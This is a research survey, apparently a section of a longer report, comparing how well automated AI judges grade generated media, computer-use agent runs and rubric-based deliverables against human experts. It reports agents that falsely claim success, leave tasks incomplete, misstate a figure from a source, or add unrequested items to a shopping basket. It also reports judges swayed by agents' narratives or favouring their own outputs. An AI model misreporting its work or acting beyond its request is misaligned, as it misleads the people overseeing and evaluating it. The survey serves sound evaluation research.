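*Modality Maturity Index* (Patel, Hupkes and Strader, 2026) reports weak agreement between people's and Gemini 3 Flash's judgments of 1,499 pieces of generated text, images, audio and video. The two agreed 70.8% of the time, and Scott's pi, a statistic similar to kappa, was 0.41. On images alone, agreement was 66.5% and pi was 0.28.

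The model and the people judged the outputs by somewhat different standards. The model counted an output as correct only if it met every part of a written rubric. The people never saw the rubric and decided for themselves whether the output was right. Agreement on plain text was hardly better than on images, at 70.9% with a pi of 0.34, so difficulty with images can't be the main reason for the disagreement.

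The model made some visual mistakes. The work it accepted but people had rejected was often an edited picture that departed from the original, even though the model had also received the original. None of these tests included documents or slides.

### Why the results differ so widely

The main results of these studies, listed in the table, range from 96% agreement to a negative correlation, but they measure different things.

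| Study | What the judge decided | Sample | Judge and people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ArtifactsBench* | Which of two responses is better | 280 requests | 91.0% | – |
| Dai and colleagues | Which page is closer to the original | 50 pairs | 86.7% | – |
| Li and colleagues | Which page is better, or a tie | 654 pairs | 70.3% | 84.6% |
| *WebRISE* | Whether the page passes on appearance | 300 pages | kappa 0.69 | kappa 0.77 |
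| Bi and colleagues | How clear the layout is | 30 explanations | correlation 0.39 | alpha 0.32 |
| Patel and colleagues | Whether an image is correct | 415 images | pi 0.28 | – |
| Zhong and colleagues | How good the work is, from images | 24 deliverables | correlation −0.259 | – |

Some of the spread comes from how agreement is measured. Li and colleagues' study allows ties, which makes a correct guess less likely, so its 70.3% is a better result than the same figure would be in *ArtifactsBench*. Agreement also depends on how much the work varies in quality, because it is easier to rank a broken page below a good one than to rank two decent pages.

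The question the judge is asked matters at least as much. Judges did well when asked about a visible fact, such as whether a diagram represents the problem, and poorly when asked to rate a whole layout with one number. But they don't always do worse on matters of taste. On 60 pages that *WebRISE* graded mostly on aesthetics, agreement (kappa) was 0.70, about the same as on pages it graded mostly on likeness to a design.

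The choice of judge made a large difference even with the same evidence. Given three screenshots and the code, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the engineers on 91.0% of pairs in *ArtifactsBench*, and Qwen on 71.3%. Most of the judges in these studies are now at least a generation old, so some of the weak results may be out of date. But the false alarms in *ScreenProof*, the most recent study, suggest that newer models have not solved the problem.

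A judge may also favour its own work. When Bi and colleagues had GPT-5 regrade five models' explanations for 20 problems, it gave its own an average of 81.8% and ranked itself first. Gemini gave GPT-5's explanations 61.2% and ranked GPT-5 last. In *WebVR*, Kimi-K2.5 judged 19 models, including itself, and narrowly came first, so its first place needs checking with another judge.

Image resolution probably matters, though none of these studies isolates its effect. A frame in *WebVR* has nearly five times as many pixels as a screenshot in *ArtifactsBench*. Many of the faults in *ScreenProof* were tiny, and the colour faults typically changed only 2.6% of the pixels in the affected part of the page. A judge could easily miss a fault that small if the software shrinks the image before the model reads it.

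### Which visual criteria can a judge handle?

Some criteria don't need a model. A program can calculate the contrast between text and background, and *WebRISE* checks it against a web accessibility standard that requires a ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 for normal text. A program can also read the position of each element on many web pages and work out whether two labels overlap or the content is wider than the window.

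Measurement has limits too. If the sales chart is a single picture, the program can't read the positions of its labels separately. It also can't distinguish a label placed on a bar on purpose from one that overlaps it by mistake. *Interaction Scaling* reports that feedback from such measurements removed many layout defects, but the team had not yet done a full study of whether people preferred the results.

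A judge can reasonably decide whether a specific, visible thing is present, such as a chart's title, if the image is large enough to read. "A reader can make out the chart" is too broad, but an evaluator could split it into yes-or-no checks: no two labels overlap, every month is readable, and the three regions have distinguishable colours. The overlap check is still the risky one, given the results in *EduIllustrate*, so the evaluator should test the judge on charts with known overlaps and on clean charts before relying on it. If the judge flags many of the clean charts, a person should review the charts it fails.

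Judgments of taste are harder to delegate to a model. A judge that compares two designs side by side can help a developer choose between models over hundreds of tasks, because some of its errors will cancel out. Errors can't cancel out on a single slide deck, so the judge's opinion that it "looks unprofessional" is a weak reason to fail it. When people themselves disagree about a design, no model can supply the correct grade, and the evaluator should either replace the criterion with something more specific or report the result as a preference.

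When a criterion is about behaviour, the grader has to use the page as well as look at it. If the sales page lets the manager filter the chart by region, the grader has to use the filter and check that the chart changes.

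## Can a grader tell from screenshots whether a computer task was completed?

Some agents work by clicking and typing in a browser, on a desktop or on a phone. The result may be a booking, a changed setting or a saved file, and some results never appear on the screen. The grader often has only a recording of the run, with a screenshot for each step and a log of the agent's actions. The best graders catch most failed runs from these recordings, but they also reject many successful ones.

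### What the last screen leaves out

Suppose the sales agent had built its workbook by operating Excel on the screen. The last screenshot shows a tidy summary sheet, and the agent reports in its closing message that everything is done. The screenshot could look just as convincing if the agent had never saved the file, if it had filtered the records forty steps earlier and copied only two regions into the summary, or if a note about the missing August file had appeared at step 12 and never again.

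*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a judge can grade a task from the final screenshot. People wrote pairs of nearly identical instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one, which took a median of 121 steps. Pairing a recording with the other instruction gives an example of a competent run that did the wrong thing. In one example, the user asks for a triangle in a logo, but the person recorded draws a pentagon, recolours it and exports it without any trouble. A judge given the instruction and only the final screenshot had a balanced accuracy of 49.1%, no better than chance. With the action log and no screenshots, it reached 57.7%.

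The best judge, GPT-5.5 with tools for opening the screenshots and logs, scored 80.9% on the harder part of the benchmark. It rejected 90.0% of the mismatched runs but also 28.2% of the correct ones. Without tools it scored 68.6%, though in that test it received every screenshot shrunk to 512 by 332 pixels, which may explain some of the difference. Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller open model, did worse with tools than without.

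The judges had the most trouble with unwanted side effects, such as posting a message to the wrong channel. GPT-5.5 identified only 24.1% of them. That figure understates how often it noticed a problem, because a judge got credit only if it also named the right type of failure. GPT-5.5 rejected nine in ten of the hard mismatches, so it must have rejected most of the side effects among them and classified many as another type of failure.

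An agent's confident closing message can also mislead a grader. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 human-labelled agent runs covering websites, phones, Ubuntu and Windows. Each judge received the last five screenshots and the text of the agent's reasoning and actions. The most accurate judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was right on 89.7% of all runs and 69.7% of a set of 284 hard runs. Marking every run in the hard set as failed would have been about as accurate. Across all judges, false passes outnumbered false fails three to one, and most errors came from accepting tasks the agent had left incomplete.

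The text affected the verdicts more than the screenshots did. Removing the text changed 22.7% of verdicts, while varying the number or choice of screenshots changed 5% to 7%, no more than rerunning the same judge did. The removed text included both the agent's reasoning and the action log, which is real evidence of what the agent typed and clicked. Removing only the reasoning changed 11.6% of verdicts and barely reduced accuracy. Sun and colleagues conclude that judges rely on the agent's own narrative. It does seem to sway them, but less than the 22.7% figure suggests.

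### Microsoft's Universal Verifier

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, April 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, a grader for web tasks that searches the whole recording and checks the agent's claims against it. The team is from Microsoft Research and the browser company Browserbase.

A model first writes a rubric from the task alone, without seeing the agent's run. In early versions, a single model call wrote the rubric and applied it, and the model tended to invent criteria that the agent had already met. The early rubrics also included criteria for things the user hadn't requested. When a user asked for a concert in Nashville and songs by its performers, one rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. An agent that had done the job failed with 5 out of 9, but without those three criteria it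 passed with 5 out of 6. Rosset and colleagues estimate that better rubrics account for about half of the verifier's improvement during development.

The criteria must not overlap, and the verifier judges each one by what the agent had reason to believe at that point. In one task, the agent had to list the members of two boy bands and find the net worth of the member with the longest surname. It wrongly chose Timberlake over Kirkpatrick, then correctly looked up Timberlake's net worth. It lost points for the choice but not for the lookup. MKA's formula does not prevent the same error from being penalized twice.

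Some criteria apply only under certain conditions. If a user wants the price of a window seat on a direct flight and there is no direct flight, the verifier drops the price criterion from the score.

The verifier then rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and selects the few most relevant to each one. In a task to find a magazine's favourite face wash and buy it on Amazon, the early screenshots matter for finding the product and the late ones for buying it. The judge that comes with WebVoyager, an older web benchmark, instead puts up to 30 screenshots into one prompt. WebJudge, another earlier grader, selects screenshots for the task as a whole, so it can leave out the evidence for a criterion that depends on one brief moment.

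Next, the verifier scores the rubric twice, once from the agent's text alone and once with the screenshots, which take precedence where the two conflict. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved on a standard measure by 6.2%, but the abstract it had opened gave 2.8%. A separate pass looks for actions nobody asked for. One agent, asked to compare delivery times for a car part, put the part in the shopping basket. Grading this way takes a lot of computation, and a run with 47 screenshots needed 65 model calls.

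### Did the agent do well, or did the user get the result?

These questions can have different answers, so the verifier returns two verdicts. The *process score* is the share of available points the agent earned on the criteria that applied. In the tests against human labels, a score of 0.8 or more counted as a pass. The *outcome verdict* is a yes or no on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

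They differ mainly when something outside the agent's control got in the way, such as a login wall, a sold-out product or a restaurant with no free tables. These failures don't lower the process score, but avoidable ones do, such as picking the wrong product, making up a fact or giving up after one attempt.

| What happened | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A login wall stopped the agent, which reported it clearly | pass | fail |
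| The agent got round a blocked site and found the right answer elsewhere | pass | pass |
| The agent chose the wrong date | loses points | fail, if the date affects the goal |
| The agent added an unrequested item to the basket | loses points | fail |
| The agent stopped before paying because it had no permission to pay | pass | pass |

When a login wall stops an agent from making a booking, a single score can't reflect both how well the agent performed and whether the user got what they asked for. A developer comparing two agents would not want the wall to count against whichever one happened to meet it, but the user still has no booking.

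The process score also shows how far an agent got. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) measures this in more detail by splitting its 305 tasks into an average of 9.2 subgoals each. People judged that agents completed 65.3% of the subgoals and never attempted 23.1%. But people find process harder to judge than outcomes. In Rosset and colleagues' study, agreement between two annotators had a kappa of 0.57 for outcomes and 0.45 for process.

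### Testing the verifier against people

Rosset and colleagues built CUAVerifierBench to test graders of this kind. It contains 246 runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft web agent, with human labels for process and outcome. Microsoft experts labelled 140 runs, and annotators hired through Browserbase labelled the other 106. The table gives the outcome results, with false passes as a share of the runs that human labellers marked as failed and false fails as a share of those they marked as passed.

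| Grader and model | False passes, Microsoft set | False passes, Browserbase set | False fails, Microsoft set | False fails, Browserbase set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 8% | 32% | 31% |
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 45% | 60% | 24% | 12% |
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 28% | 44% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 40% | 33% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 26% | 57% | 29% |

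The paper's headline comparison is between the Universal Verifier's 1% and 8% and the results of older graders running on their original, much weaker models. When the older graders run on the same model as the Universal Verifier, most of the gap on the Microsoft set disappears. On the Browserbase set, the Universal Verifier keeps a clear advantage but still fails nearly a third of the runs that people passed.

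Both sets of labels also favour the verifier somewhat. Its designers used the Microsoft set to improve it, so the 1% comes from runs they had tuned it on. The Browserbase annotators first judged each run on their own, then saw the verifier's verdict and reasoning and could change their answers. The table uses their second answers. Measured against their first answers, the verifier's false-pass rate was 5%, but it failed 62% of the runs that people had passed, and its kappa with the annotators was only 0.39, compared with 0.57 between the annotators themselves. The paper's conclusion that the verifier agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other therefore holds only for the second answers.

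The annotators changed 34 outcome judgments, 31 of them from success to failure, and it is unclear whether the original or revised judgments should count as the gold labels. Some of the changes were clearly right. One task asked for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent had set the filters properly, so an annotator trusted the result, but a cheaper car was visible in the list. In another task, the agent listed plausible services for a UPS location, but they appeared in none of the screenshots. The same annotator described "filling in gaps with 'likely true' background knowledge". However, people who have just read a confident explanation are more likely to agree with it, and the study can't separate that effect from real corrections.

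The low false-pass rate therefore looks reliable, but the false-fail rate could be from about 30% to 60%. A verifier like this suits a developer who is collecting successful runs to train on and can do without the good ones it rejects, but it would make an agent's success rate look too low.

### Could an agent have designed it?

The verifier has about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts, which a human expert refined over 32 experiments in three weeks. Rosset and colleagues gave Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, the same job, providing the code and the general design principles but blanking out the prompts. It finished in about a day, and they report that it reached 70% of expert quality in 5% of the time. The kappa for its version levelled off around 0.55, compared with about 0.7 for the expert's, a ratio closer to 80%.

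The agent mostly adjusted thresholds and tightened the wording for individual failures. The expert made larger changes after reading many runs. For instance, the expert noticed that the verifier was failing agents over trivial issues and wrote a general rule to separate minor issues from critical failures.

When the agent started from the expert's finished prompts, it beat the expert's best result. Its most useful change was to give the outcome step the rubric score and, if that score was 95% or higher, require the verifier to name a specific critical problem before failing the run. The size of the gain is uncertain because repeated tests of identical prompts gave kappas between 0.64 and 0.71, and the agent's prompts were scored on the same 140 runs it used to tune them.

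### VeriCUA: inspecting the machine afterwards

The Universal Verifier uses only the recording. If the agent never saved the workbook, the recording may not clearly show that, but anyone with access to the computer could check by opening the file.

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a grader from Google and the University of Hong Kong that does this when it can. The grader first inspects the machine to learn which apps, folders and databases exist. It then writes a rubric and chooses how to check each requirement, such as by reading a file, querying an app's database or taking a new screenshot. It cannot change anything on the machine. The paper's lead author also led the OSReward study.

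VeriCUA tracks where each piece of evidence came from. It can use the agent's closing message to decide where to look, but never as proof that a requirement is met. On a live machine, it needs at least one piece of lasting evidence, such as a saved file, to rule a requirement met. It needs two separate checks to rule one unmet. If the evidence doesn't support either ruling, VeriCUA abstains, and the researchers count that as a fail.

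When the grader has only a recording, it reviews the run up to three times, looking for supporting evidence and then for contradictions. If the result is still unclear, it uses its initial judgment, which is based on the last five screenshots and the log. The table compares its accuracy with that of the best other grader in each test. All the graders used Gemini 3 Flash.

| Evidence | Test set | VeriCUA | Best other grader |
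|---|---|---|---|
| Live machine | AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 90.5% | 82.4% |
| Live machine | OSWorld (desktop) | 79.5% | 75.9% |
| Live machine | ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 86.4% | 76.9% |
| Recording | AndroidWorld | 94.3% | 91.2% |
| Recording | OSWorld | 86.3% | 83.4% |
| Recording | WebArena (simulated websites) | 82.7% | 81.3% |
| Recording | OSReward, all runs | 87.2% | 83.7% |
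| Recording | OSReward, hard runs | 70.4% | 65.7% |

On live machines, VeriCUA reached a decision on 70% to 82% of runs and was right on 88.7% to 95.1% of those. It passed 7.7% of failed runs on AndroidWorld, 13.9% on OSWorld and 5.4% on ScienceBoard. A judge given only the final screenshot passed 15.4%, 27.9% and 24.8% of failed runs, respectively.

The OSWorld figure is probably too high, because the labels used to check the grader came from the benchmark's own scripts, which make mistakes. The researchers found that about 18 of the 28 false passes were runs the script had wrongly failed. Without those, the rate would be around 5%. The ScienceBoard accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the agent failed 76.3% of the tasks, so a grader that failed every run would have been 76.3% accurate.

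In the recording results, a simple judge from the OSReward study, which used the same model as VeriCUA in a single call, scored 87.0% on the full set, almost the same as VeriCUA's 87.2%. VeriCUA's careful search helped on the hard runs, where the simple judge scored 57.0%. But most hard runs are failures, so a stricter grader gains accuracy just by rejecting more. Balanced accuracy, which gives successes and failures equal weight, rose only from 65.2% to 68.3% on those runs.

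Two cases show what the other graders missed. In one, a user wanted a phone agent to record one video, but the agent recorded three clips and reported success. Both other graders passed it, while VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media storage. In the other case, VeriCUA had only a recording of the agent's steps. The agent's answer named a park and read well, and two of three other judges accepted it, but a map in the recording, 18 steps before the end, showed a closer park.

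### What access to the machine adds

A test on AndroidWorld compared the VeriCUA grader using visual inspection alone with the same grader also reading files and databases. Access to this stored data mainly helped the grader recognise good work, more than it helped catch agents that falsely claimed success.

| | Screen only | Screen and stored data |
|---|---|---|
| Runs decided | 45% | 82% |
| Successful runs recognised | 57.6% | 87.9% |
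| False passes | 3 | 3 |

A strict grader abstains when it can't see the result, so the extra evidence turned abstentions into correct passes. In one run, the agent built a playback queue in the right order and the app's database recorded that order, but both of the other graders marked the run as failed. For a more lenient grader, which passes runs on thin evidence, the stored data would probably help by catching wrong passes.

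Inspecting the application before writing the checks also mattered. Another grader had full access to the machine but wrote its script without this step. On ScienceBoard, it passed 21.7% of failed runs, four times VeriCUA's rate.

Inspecting the machine takes time, so a grader can start with evidence that is quicker to check. The grader in *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts with the last screenshot and a summary of the actions, then opens earlier screenshots, and queries the machine only if doubt remains. The paper argues that checking a task is often much easier than doing it. For example, an agent buying a book has to search, order and pay, while a verifier only has to open the order page. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55.9% of the paper's desktop tasks as the agent and gave the right verdict on 83.1% as the verifier. This gap overstates how much easier checking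 is, because a verifier chooses between only two answers and can often guess correctly.

A grader that can check the machine's state still needs the recording, because the state can show that a file exists but may not show whether the agent asked permission before paying. The grader may also be unable to tell what the agent changed without a record of the machine's state before the run. VeriCUA saves one on AndroidWorld, so it can count new videos and ignore old ones.

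A grader often can't inspect the system where the task was done. It can't query an airline's database, for example, and the computer used in an archived run may no longer exist. *Screenshots Are Not State* (Abrich, 2026), a paper from the company OpenAdapt.AI, lists other ways to check a saved record. A grader can look for a confirmation on the same screen, reopen the record, read it from a separate login, or query the database if it has access. For a flight booking, the grader could reopen the "my trips" page.

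Evaluators who run their own machines can save a snapshot when the agent stops. On AndroidWorld, a grader can later restore the snapshot in about 15 seconds and inspect the phone. For websites, evaluators can at least save each page's structure along with its image. On a set of WebArena recordings, adding page structure let VeriCUA decide 75% of runs from the evidence, up from 33%. Its accuracy stayed at 80.0% because its initial judgments had been right about as often, but more of its verdicts now came with evidence that a person could check.

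## How often do automated graders agree with experts and with themselves?

The best model judges are now about as accurate as trained people at deciding whether a piece of work meets one clearly written criterion. They do worse when the evidence is spread through a long coding run, and far worse when they have to choose the better of two research ideas. A judge usually gives the same verdict when it grades the same work again, even when that verdict is wrong.

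### One criterion at a time

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a benchmark that tests judges instead of agents. Each of its 2,458 items consists of an agent's output, a single criterion and a human label. The outputs are research reports in 1,615 items, averaging about 7,100 tokens, and coding agents' trajectories in the other 843, averaging about 49,400 tokens and running to as many as 180 turns.

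Two groups of people, one hired and one internal, independently labelled every item. They agreed on 90.4% of the items (kappa 0.81), and the researchers resolved their disagreements by rechecking the evidence. The labelling took about 500 hours.

The score is balanced accuracy, calculated for each of four categories of criteria and then averaged. Using balanced accuracy matters most for the coding items, because the agents met 698 of the 843 criteria. The table shows six of the 18 judges.

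| Judge | Research reports | Coding trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 74.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| People (average of the two groups) | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best judge matches people on research reports and comes within about a point of them on coding. All these models date from spring 2026 or earlier, so newer judges may do better.

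The human average for coding combines two very different scores, 94.8 for the hired annotators and 86.2 for the internal group. GPT-5.4 beat the internal group but trailed the hired annotators by five points. People also have an advantage because the benchmark compares them with labels they helped create. If both groups made the same mistake, it became the gold label, and a judge that gave the right answer lost marks.

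Small models appear to grade reports nearly as well as large ones do, but not coding work. To judge a trajectory, a model may have to follow dozens of tool calls, failed attempts and repairs in order. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8 on criteria about planning but 72.1 on criteria about tool use. These category scores are rough because the coding set has only 145 unmet criteria across four categories.

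### Accepting too little, or asking for too much

Peng and colleagues read the leading models' mistakes and found two main kinds. In one, the judge accepts partial evidence. For example, a criterion required a table row to include a study's title, its F-test (a statistical result) and industry diversification, but Qwen3.5-27B passed a row that gave the market, the period and the main conclusion instead.

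In the other, the judge adds a requirement. One research report met a criterion by describing GitHub's filters for code that matches public code, but Claude Opus 4.7 marked the criterion as unmet because the report had not explicitly called the filters a necessary measure.

A judge can also replace the criterion with a rule of its own, such as the usually sensible rule that an agent should reply in the user's language. One criterion required the agent to write to the user in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro passed an agent that wrote in English, because the user had written in English.

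Some of these errors may come from the instructions. The annotators had a long guideline that required positive evidence before they marked a criterion as met. The coding judges had a much shorter prompt, with instructions to pass an agent that clearly followed a requirement and fail one that clearly violated it. The prompt didn't cover requirements that applied only in a situation that never arose. GPT-5.4's most common error on coding was treating such requirements as ones the agent had missed.

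Judges with similar scores make mostly different mistakes. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the overlap between two judges' errors averaged 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding. If overlap means the share of a pair's combined errors that both judges made, two unrelated judges that were each wrong on 8% of items would overlap by about 4%. The leading judges therefore share more errors than unrelated judges would. A second judge from a different company should still be a useful check, although the study didn't test one.

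The same judge can be strict on one kind of task and lenient on another. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding and lenient on reports, while Claude Opus 4.7 was the reverse.

### Prompts, batches and votes

Evaluators often try to improve a judge by rewording its prompt or taking a majority vote over several runs. To save money, they may ask for several verdicts in one call. Peng and colleagues tested all three practices on a fifth of the benchmark with six models, none of them among the top three on coding. The table shows the change in coding score, in points, for four of these models.

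| Change | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GLM-5.1 | Seed 2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt | −9.2 | −1.0 | −4.6 | +2.8 |
| Flexible prompt | −2.5 | −8.1 | −4.1 | +1.8 |
| Two criteria per call | −20.0 | −8.9 | −4.9 | −1.9 |
| Four criteria per call | −31.3 | −26.0 | −23.0 | −15.7 |
| Five criteria per call | −19.7 | −31.6 | −35.4 | −25.8 |
| Majority of three votes | +2.3 | +3.3 | +1.1 | +0.4 |
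| Majority of five votes | +3.0 | +4.3 | +1.6 | +0.3 |
| Majority of nine votes | +2.7 | +4.0 | +2.8 | +0.6 |

Small changes in this table mean little. If the subset had the same mix of labels as the full set, it contained only about 29 unmet coding criteria. Changing the verdict on one of those would typically move a judge's score by nearly two points.

The strict prompt told judges to pass only explicit and complete fulfilment, and the flexible one told them to accept equivalent wording. Neither prompt improved all six judges. The strict prompt raised the two weakest, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-27B, by 8.5 and 11.8 points. The paper concludes that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt, but Kimi K2.6, the strongest judge, lost 9.2 points with the strict prompt. An evaluator can't assume a prompt that helped one judge will help another.

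Batching, or grading several criteria in one call, lowered scores the most. On research reports, putting two to four criteria in one call changed scores by between −6.5 and +2.3 points. On coding, every judge scored lower once a call held four or five criteria. GLM-5.1 scored 80.8 on the full coding set, so a loss of 35 points would leave it no better than chance. Formatting may explain some of the loss, because the benchmark assigns a random verdict whenever its software can't read a judge's reply. That may happen more often when one reply contains several verdicts.

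MKA's grader returns an average of 71 verdicts at the end of one session and still agrees closely with experts. It can reopen a file for each criterion, and it inspects finished deliverables rather than a 49,000-token log. Nobody has published a comparison with a grader that judges MKA's criteria one at a time, so any loss of agreement from batching them is unknown.

Voting helps a little, and most of the gain comes within three to five votes. Suppose a judge has a probability *p* of giving the right verdict on a criterion, and its runs are independent. The probability that a majority of three is right is then:

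p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Taking the majority verdict from repeated runs of a grader makes its occasional errors less likely but its habitual errors more likely. If each run independently has a 0.8 chance of being correct, three votes raise the chance of a correct verdict to 0.90 and nine raise it to 0.98. If each run has a 0.4 chance, three votes lower it to 0.35 and nine lower it to 0.27.

Taking the majority of three votes made GPT-OSS-120B more accurate on the 80.2% of coding criteria it usually judged correctly and less accurate on the 19.8% it usually got wrong. On the latter, a single vote was correct 10.5% of the time and a majority of three 6.5%. The model's overall score rose by 0.6 points with three votes, but with nine it was 3.6 points below the single-vote score.

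### Graders against working professionals

Singh and colleagues compared the MKA grader with experts in each task's field. For each of 50 tasks, three experts graded the same deliverable without knowing which model had made it, and gave a written reason for every verdict. The grader assessed each deliverable three times. It agreed with the experts on 96.2% of criteria, and the experts agreed with each other on 99.8%.

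The paper describes this as matching 96.4% of human agreement. But the grader disagreed with an expert on 3.8% of criteria, about 19 times as often as another expert did.

The grader passed 7.1% of the criteria that the experts failed, and failed 2.1% of those they passed. With only 50 tasks, the true false-pass rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 11%.

The causes resemble those in RuVerBench. Some false passes occurred because the agent settled on a wrong value but mentioned the right one elsewhere. The simple script in the sales job made the same error. The grader also passed work that had the right content but lacked a required label. Many false fails occurred because the grader required particular wording or structure where the experts accepted an equivalent.

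Heiner and colleagues report a smaller study for sudo L7. Software engineers judged individual criteria on agents' attempts and chose the better of two attempts at the same task. On five tasks, a second engineer repeated the work without seeing the first engineer's labels. The table shows how often the second engineer and three model graders agreed with the first engineer.

| | Second engineer | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
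|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on criteria (293) | 85% | 85% | 86% | 86% |
| Preferred attempt (15 pairs) | 14 | 14 | 13 | 9 |

GPT-6 Astra agreed with the engineer on individual criteria as often as any other grader did, but it chose the same attempt in only 9 of 15 pairs. A few criteria can decide an attempt's quality, so a grader can judge most criteria correctly and still prefer the worse attempt. Fifteen pairs are too few to show that this happened here, because GPT-6 Astra's true rate of agreement on pairs could be anywhere from 32% to 84%.

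The oldest of these comparisons comes from GDPval in 2025. Patwardhan and colleagues asked professionals to judge an AI system's deliverable against a human expert's, and built an automatic grader on GPT-5 to do the same. The grader agreed with a professional 65.7% of the time, while two professionals agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. When one chose a tie and the other chose a winner, that counted as half agreement.

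Those figures exclude 12 of the 220 public tasks because the grader could not mark them reliably. Some needed internet access or programming languages other than Python, and others involved sounds other than speech, which the grader had trouble with.

### Why 96% and 66% are not on the same scale

Newer models are surely better graders, but the studies also addressed very different questions, so the rise from 66% in 2025 to 96% in 2026 does not reflect steady progress alone.

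Singh and colleagues borrowed their agreement formula from GDPval, so the calculations are nearly identical, but they apply to different kinds of judgment. An MKA expert decides whether a cell contains a stated value, while a GDPval professional weighs accuracy, layout, relevance and style, and then picks a winner. Agreement between people was 99.8% for MKA and 70.8% for GDPval.

| Study | What the grader decided | How the sample was chosen | Grader and people | People with each other |
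|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Whether work meets a criterion | Higher-weight criteria, with some routine passes removed | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| Heiner and colleagues | Whether work meets a criterion | Five tasks that two engineers labelled | 85–86% | 85% |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Which deliverable is better, or a tie | Public tasks the grader could handle | 65.7% | 70.8% |

Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of RuVerBench's source criteria because they were ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as a demand for "the most up-to-date information" with no date to measure it against. Real rubrics contain such criteria, and RuVerBench doesn't measure how judges handle them.

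Singh and colleagues tested only criteria with weights from 3 to 5, which make up about 52% of the benchmark. The grader may do better or worse on the rest, which include many small formatting checks. In sudo L7, a grader may have to judge whether the agent explained a risk clearly or questioned a bad assumption. Two good engineers can disagree about that, so a grader with 85% agreement on sudo L7 is not necessarily worse than one with 96% on MKA.

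The results are also hard to compare because the studies use different measures, though one can be converted to balanced accuracy. The MKA grader agreed with experts on 92.9% of the criteria they marked as failed and 97.9% of those they marked as passed. Its balanced accuracy is therefore about 95%, close to the best RuVerBench score on research reports. Heiner and colleagues don't publish separate rates for false passes and false fails, so the same conversion isn't possible for sudo L7.

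The labelling procedure probably raised agreement in sudo L7. When all three model graders agreed, both engineers saw the verdict before confirming or overturning it, which could pull each engineer towards the models and towards the other engineer. As in Rosset and colleagues' study of web agents, real corrections are hard to separate from deference to a model's verdict.

The sudo L7 figures also don't show how far to trust the leaderboard, because GPT-6 Sol, which grades the benchmark, was not one of the three models in the published comparison. Heiner and colleagues chose it after an internal comparison using these human labels and judged it on par with more expensive graders, but they have not published the results.

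People agree less closely with automatic scores when they grade with their own rubrics. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, had three annotators write rubrics for answers to business-school cases before seeing the automatic ones. Across ten assignments, the automatic scores correlated at 0.54 with the annotators' scores. The annotators later rated 96% of the automatic scores as acceptable or mainly acceptable, but that is a much easier test to pass.

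Agreement varies even more when other kinds of work are included. Im's small judge matched the database check in 56% of customer-service conversations, and studies of visual work range from 96% agreement to a negative correlation. A grader's agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing the question, the sample and the human baseline.

### Grading the same work again

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, measured how often a judge's verdicts change when it grades the same code again. Models explored a codebase and wrote rubrics for fixing a problem in it. The researchers took 100 criteria from each of two rubric writers and had GPT-5 apply each criterion five times to the same piece of code. They called a criterion *flaky* if the five verdicts were not all the same.

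Of the criteria written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2% were flaky, compared with 9% of those written by the smaller Qwen3-32B. The same judge was used for both, so the difference probably comes from the criteria, although part of it could be chance with samples this small. Raghavendra and colleagues credit the low rates to their instruction that each criterion be atomic and self-contained. Even at 2%, a rubric as long as the average one in MKA would contain one or two flaky criteria.

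With criteria this clear, a stronger judge added little. The researchers used rubric scores to pick the best of 16 attempted fixes for each problem. The chosen fix passed the official tests 52.6% of the time with GPT-5 mini as the judge and 55.0% with GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, a difference within the margin of error.

Total scores vary even less, because changes in individual judgments partly cancel out. When Peng and colleagues repeated their coding tests, the judges' overall scores typically varied by 0.25 to 1 point. Consistent scores can still be wrong, since a judge such as GPT-OSS-120B can make the same errors each time.

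Judges can also agree on how models rank overall while disagreeing about particular answers. In Patel and colleagues' business-case study, three small judges put three models in the same overall order, but they ranked the models' answers identically on only 35% of the 615 questions. The overall order may be enough for choosing a model, but a student who wants feedback on one answer would get quite different advice from different judges.

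### Does a judge favour its own family?

Models may give higher grades to work that they or closely related models produced. In Bi and colleagues' study, GPT-5 ranked its own illustrated explanations first, while Gemini ranked them last. The large studies of agents' work offer only indirect evidence of this bias.

In GDPval, the GPT-5 grader agreed with professionals less often about capable OpenAI models than about other companies' models. Patwardhan and colleagues see this as consistent with self-preference. It may also be that these choices are harder, because human agreement falls too when a model's work gets closer to an expert's.

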